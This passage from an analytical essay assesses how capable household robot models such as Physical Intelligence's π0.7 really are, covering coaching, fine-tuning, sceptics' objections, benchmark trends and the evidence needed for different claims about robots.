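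π0.7 needed more help with long tasks. Loading the air fryer has only four scored steps (opening the fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the fryer), but π0.7 did just part of the task until a person coached it. The team also coached it through emptying the fryer and toasting a bagel.

The older π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly even with coaching because they often could not follow the instructions. π0.7 is therefore mainly better at carrying out unfamiliar steps, but the coach still had to work out what those steps were.

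After the team trained the system's upper layer on the coaching sessions, the robot did about as well alone on five tasks as it had with a live coach, and nobody had to teleoperate it to collect more data. But the air fryer was no longer an untrained task by then, because people had taught the robot the order of the steps. The result shows that teaching can take little effort, but not that the robot can work out a new appliance for itself.

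A language model might eventually replace the human coach. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested language models as supervisors of learned robot policies. Even the best models made the policies somewhat worse overall, but they helped on tasks that a policy couldn't do alone.

π0.7 transferred well to a new robot without a coach. In the shirt-folding test on heavy industrial arms, it and the expert operators both succeeded about 80% of the time. The ten operators averaged 375 hours of experience and made three attempts each, without practising on those arms. Their average progress was slightly higher, at 90.9% against 85.6% for π0.7. With only 30 human attempts, the operators' true success rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 95%, so the two may be less evenly matched than they look. The operators would also presumably improve with practice.

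Ai and colleagues also trained two versions of π0.7, one without the fifth of the data that had the most varied tasks and one without a random fifth. The first did much worse than the second on short tasks that neither had been trained on. Since both had lost the same amount of data, variety seems to matter more than quantity.

π0.7 has success rates of 60 to 80% on new tasks. If the results were independent, it would complete three such tasks in a row between 22% and 51% of the time.

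It is also hard to establish that a robot has had no training on a task. Besides the two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, the company found related footage of a different arm in DROID, a public dataset. Ai and colleagues reply that generalization means recombining familiar pieces, and that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is completely new. That is reasonable if the owner only wants a cooked potato, but whether the behaviour is new matters for predicting what the robot can do next. A chore that resembles nothing in the data, perhaps cleaning a dishwasher filter, could have a success rate far below 60%. Researchers could test this by ranking new tasks by their similarity to the training data and measuring how quickly success falls as similarity decreases.

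### How much robots still depend on fine-tuning

In December 2025, four months before π0.7, Physical Intelligence took a different approach to new tasks. It fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 separately for each of Benjie Holson's challenges, such as using a key or washing a greasy pan (*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, 2025). Because an outsider chose the tasks, they test breadth better than a company's own list would.

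Most tasks required less than nine hours of new data. The company fine-tuned a vision-language model with no robot pretraining for comparison. It never completed a task and averaged 9% progress, while the policies based on π0.6 averaged 52% success and 72% progress. Robot pretraining therefore made new tasks much easier to learn, but the robot still needed data for each one. At nine hours per task, 100 chores would require up to 900 hours of data, and the robot might still fail in about half of its attempts.

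Two of the hardest challenges were physically impossible for the robot, so more training can't solve them. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a tool.

π0.7 has since done several of the Olympic tasks without separate fine-tuning, including making a peanut butter sandwich, and came close to the specialist policies. A single model can therefore hold many trained skills at once. However, these tasks were in its training data.

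Companies that use the models commercially still fine-tune them. Physical Intelligence announced the Pi API in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026). Customers upload data from their own robots, fine-tune a model on Physical Intelligence's computers and run it over the internet. They then test the model and use its failures to decide what data to collect next.

The early uses are varied. One customer, Actor, has a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab. Another, Almond, spent four days improving a model until its two-armed robot could smooth the edges of parts used to build the robot itself. These examples support the claim that one model can be a starting point for many jobs, but they don't show that a customer can skip further training.

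A model that has been fine-tuned for a new task may have had some ability at it beforehand. For example, a business may fine-tune a model that already works 70% of the time because the business needs 99%. But a household can't be expected to collect demonstrations for each new chore, so a home robot would need either a better base model or a much easier method of teaching, such as coaching.

### The sceptics' case

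Brooks argues that the economic case for humanoids depends on their ability to do nearly any manual job, which requires hands about as capable as a person's. Yet companies train them mostly on video or teleoperation, which record movement but very little touch or force. He argues that learning from large datasets worked for speech and images partly because engineers first processed the signals in ways based on human hearing and vision. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace human manual workers within decades.

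Brooks used Holson's challenges to illustrate the problem. The two work together at Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed most of the challenges with simple grippers and no touch sensing. Holson had picked peanut butter spreading because he thought it needed force feedback, and turning a sock inside out because he thought it needed many-fingered hands. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as saying "I was wrong on all those counts", and he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

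This is strong evidence that such tasks don't require touch. Touch might still be necessary for doing them reliably, since the success rate was 52%. But π0.7 has no touch sensors and often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, so if touch is essential, it is probably for particular tasks or for reliability well above 90%.

Brooks also wrote that robot hands that do well at one task "do not generalize at all well" to others. π0.7's results on untrained tasks are evidence against this, at least for simple grippers. The Olympics results are not, because the company trained for each task.

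MIT Technology Review made a similar case in October 2026. According to a summary in *Media Monitor*, the article reported that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said that no humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics disagreed that more data will solve the problem and estimated that robots are ten years away from doing useful work in homes.

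The article discounts the air-fryer result because Physical Intelligence later found related data. That data is a fair reason not to call the task completely new, but it doesn't explain why π0.7 succeeded at a range of untrained tasks when older models did much worse. "Highly likely to fail" is too strong for a model that succeeds at such tasks 60 to 80% of the time, unless "outside its training data" means tasks unlike anything the model has seen, which few published tests cover.

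Some optimistic forecasts have also done badly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in January that humanoids would match human ability in 2026. By September, Figure's robots were still failing nearly half their trials at chores they had trained for.

### The reply from the pace of improvement

Optimists can point out that the sceptics' examples go out of date quickly. Physical Intelligence released π0 in October 2024. In April 2025 it released a model that could clean up unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, and in March 2026 one with memory for tasks of more than ten minutes. A month later, π0.7 matched specialist policies from November 2025. The Economist's November briefing *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) adds "sooner than you think" in its headline and suggests that the robots may go to homes first.

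New abilities do not necessarily mean a higher success rate, though. Physical Intelligence often changed the tasks as well as the model, so results from its releases do not show a single trend. The BEHAVIOR competition in simulated homes is a better measure because the 2025 and 2026 systems attempted the same 50 tasks. Success rose from 11.2% for the 2025 winner to 38.1% for a leading 2026 system.

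How fast that is depends on how the trend continues. The failure rate fell by about 30% in a year, from 88.8% to 61.9%. If it kept falling by the same proportion each year, the success rate would reach 99% in about 11 years. But the ratio of successes to failures rose nearly fivefold, from 0.13 to 0.62, and if it kept growing at that rate, the success rate would reach 99% in about three years. Both calculations fit the same two results, and neither accounts for the difficulty of moving from simulation to a real home. The pace of improvement is therefore a good reason to doubt claims that a chore is decades away, but we can't yet tell from it whether the wait will be Hurst's ten years or much shorter.

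### A ladder of claims

A company can make its claim testable by stating exactly what the robot should be able to do. The table starts with the easiest claim to support.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| It did the task once | An uncut video at normal speed, with the number of attempts and all human help disclosed |
| It does the task reliably here | Every attempt counted, a definition of success set beforehand, and enough trials for the stated success rate |
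| It does the task in new homes | Homes and objects absent from training, no tuning on site, and results for each home |
| It works all day without help | Full days of mixed chores, including charging, with every intervention counted and no resets |
| It does tasks it was not trained for | New tasks chosen by outsiders after training ends, no coaching, and a search for similar training data |

A video of a robot completing a task shows that it did the task once. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that this may be the one success in 100 attempts. Even a short clip would be much more informative if the failed attempts were disclosed.

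A claim that a robot does a task with 90% reliability in one setting needs at least 29 trials without a failure, and claims of higher reliability need far more. The trials should include awkward starting arrangements that occur in normal use, such as a nearly full dishwasher.

**It does the task in new homes.** A company could show that its robot is at least 90% reliable in at least 90% of homes by running 29 trials in each of 29 randomly chosen homes without a failure. That total of 841 trials is about twice the size of Figure's test. A company that claims only an average success rate across homes would need fewer trials per home.

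**It works all day without help.** The robot has to choose the next chore, deal with any mess it makes and return to unfinished work after charging. If it does 20 chores a day and completes each one 99% of the time, it will get through about 82% of days without a failure (0.99²⁰), so somebody would have to help on roughly one day in five or six. To get through 95% of days without a failure, it would need to complete about 99.7% of its chores.

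**The robot does tasks it was not trained for.** Outsiders should choose the tasks, because a company that knows its training data can pick tasks close to it. Ideally, they would draw the tasks at random from a long list of household chores. If a robot did five randomly drawn chores reliably, testers could conclude with 95% confidence that it can do more than half of the list (0.05^(1/5) ≈ 55%). The only instruction should be the sort of request a new owner would make. If the robot needs an hour of coaching first, the company can claim that it learns quickly, which would also be valuable, but not that it could already do the chore.

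There may be evidence for a harder claim about a robot but not for an easier one. For example, π0.7 has done tasks it wasn't trained on, but nobody has shown it working through a full day of chores. A product that does most chores in most homes has to meet all the requirements at once. Testing familiar chores in new homes and new chores in a laboratory wouldn't show whether a robot can do a new chore in a new home, which an owner might request on the first day.
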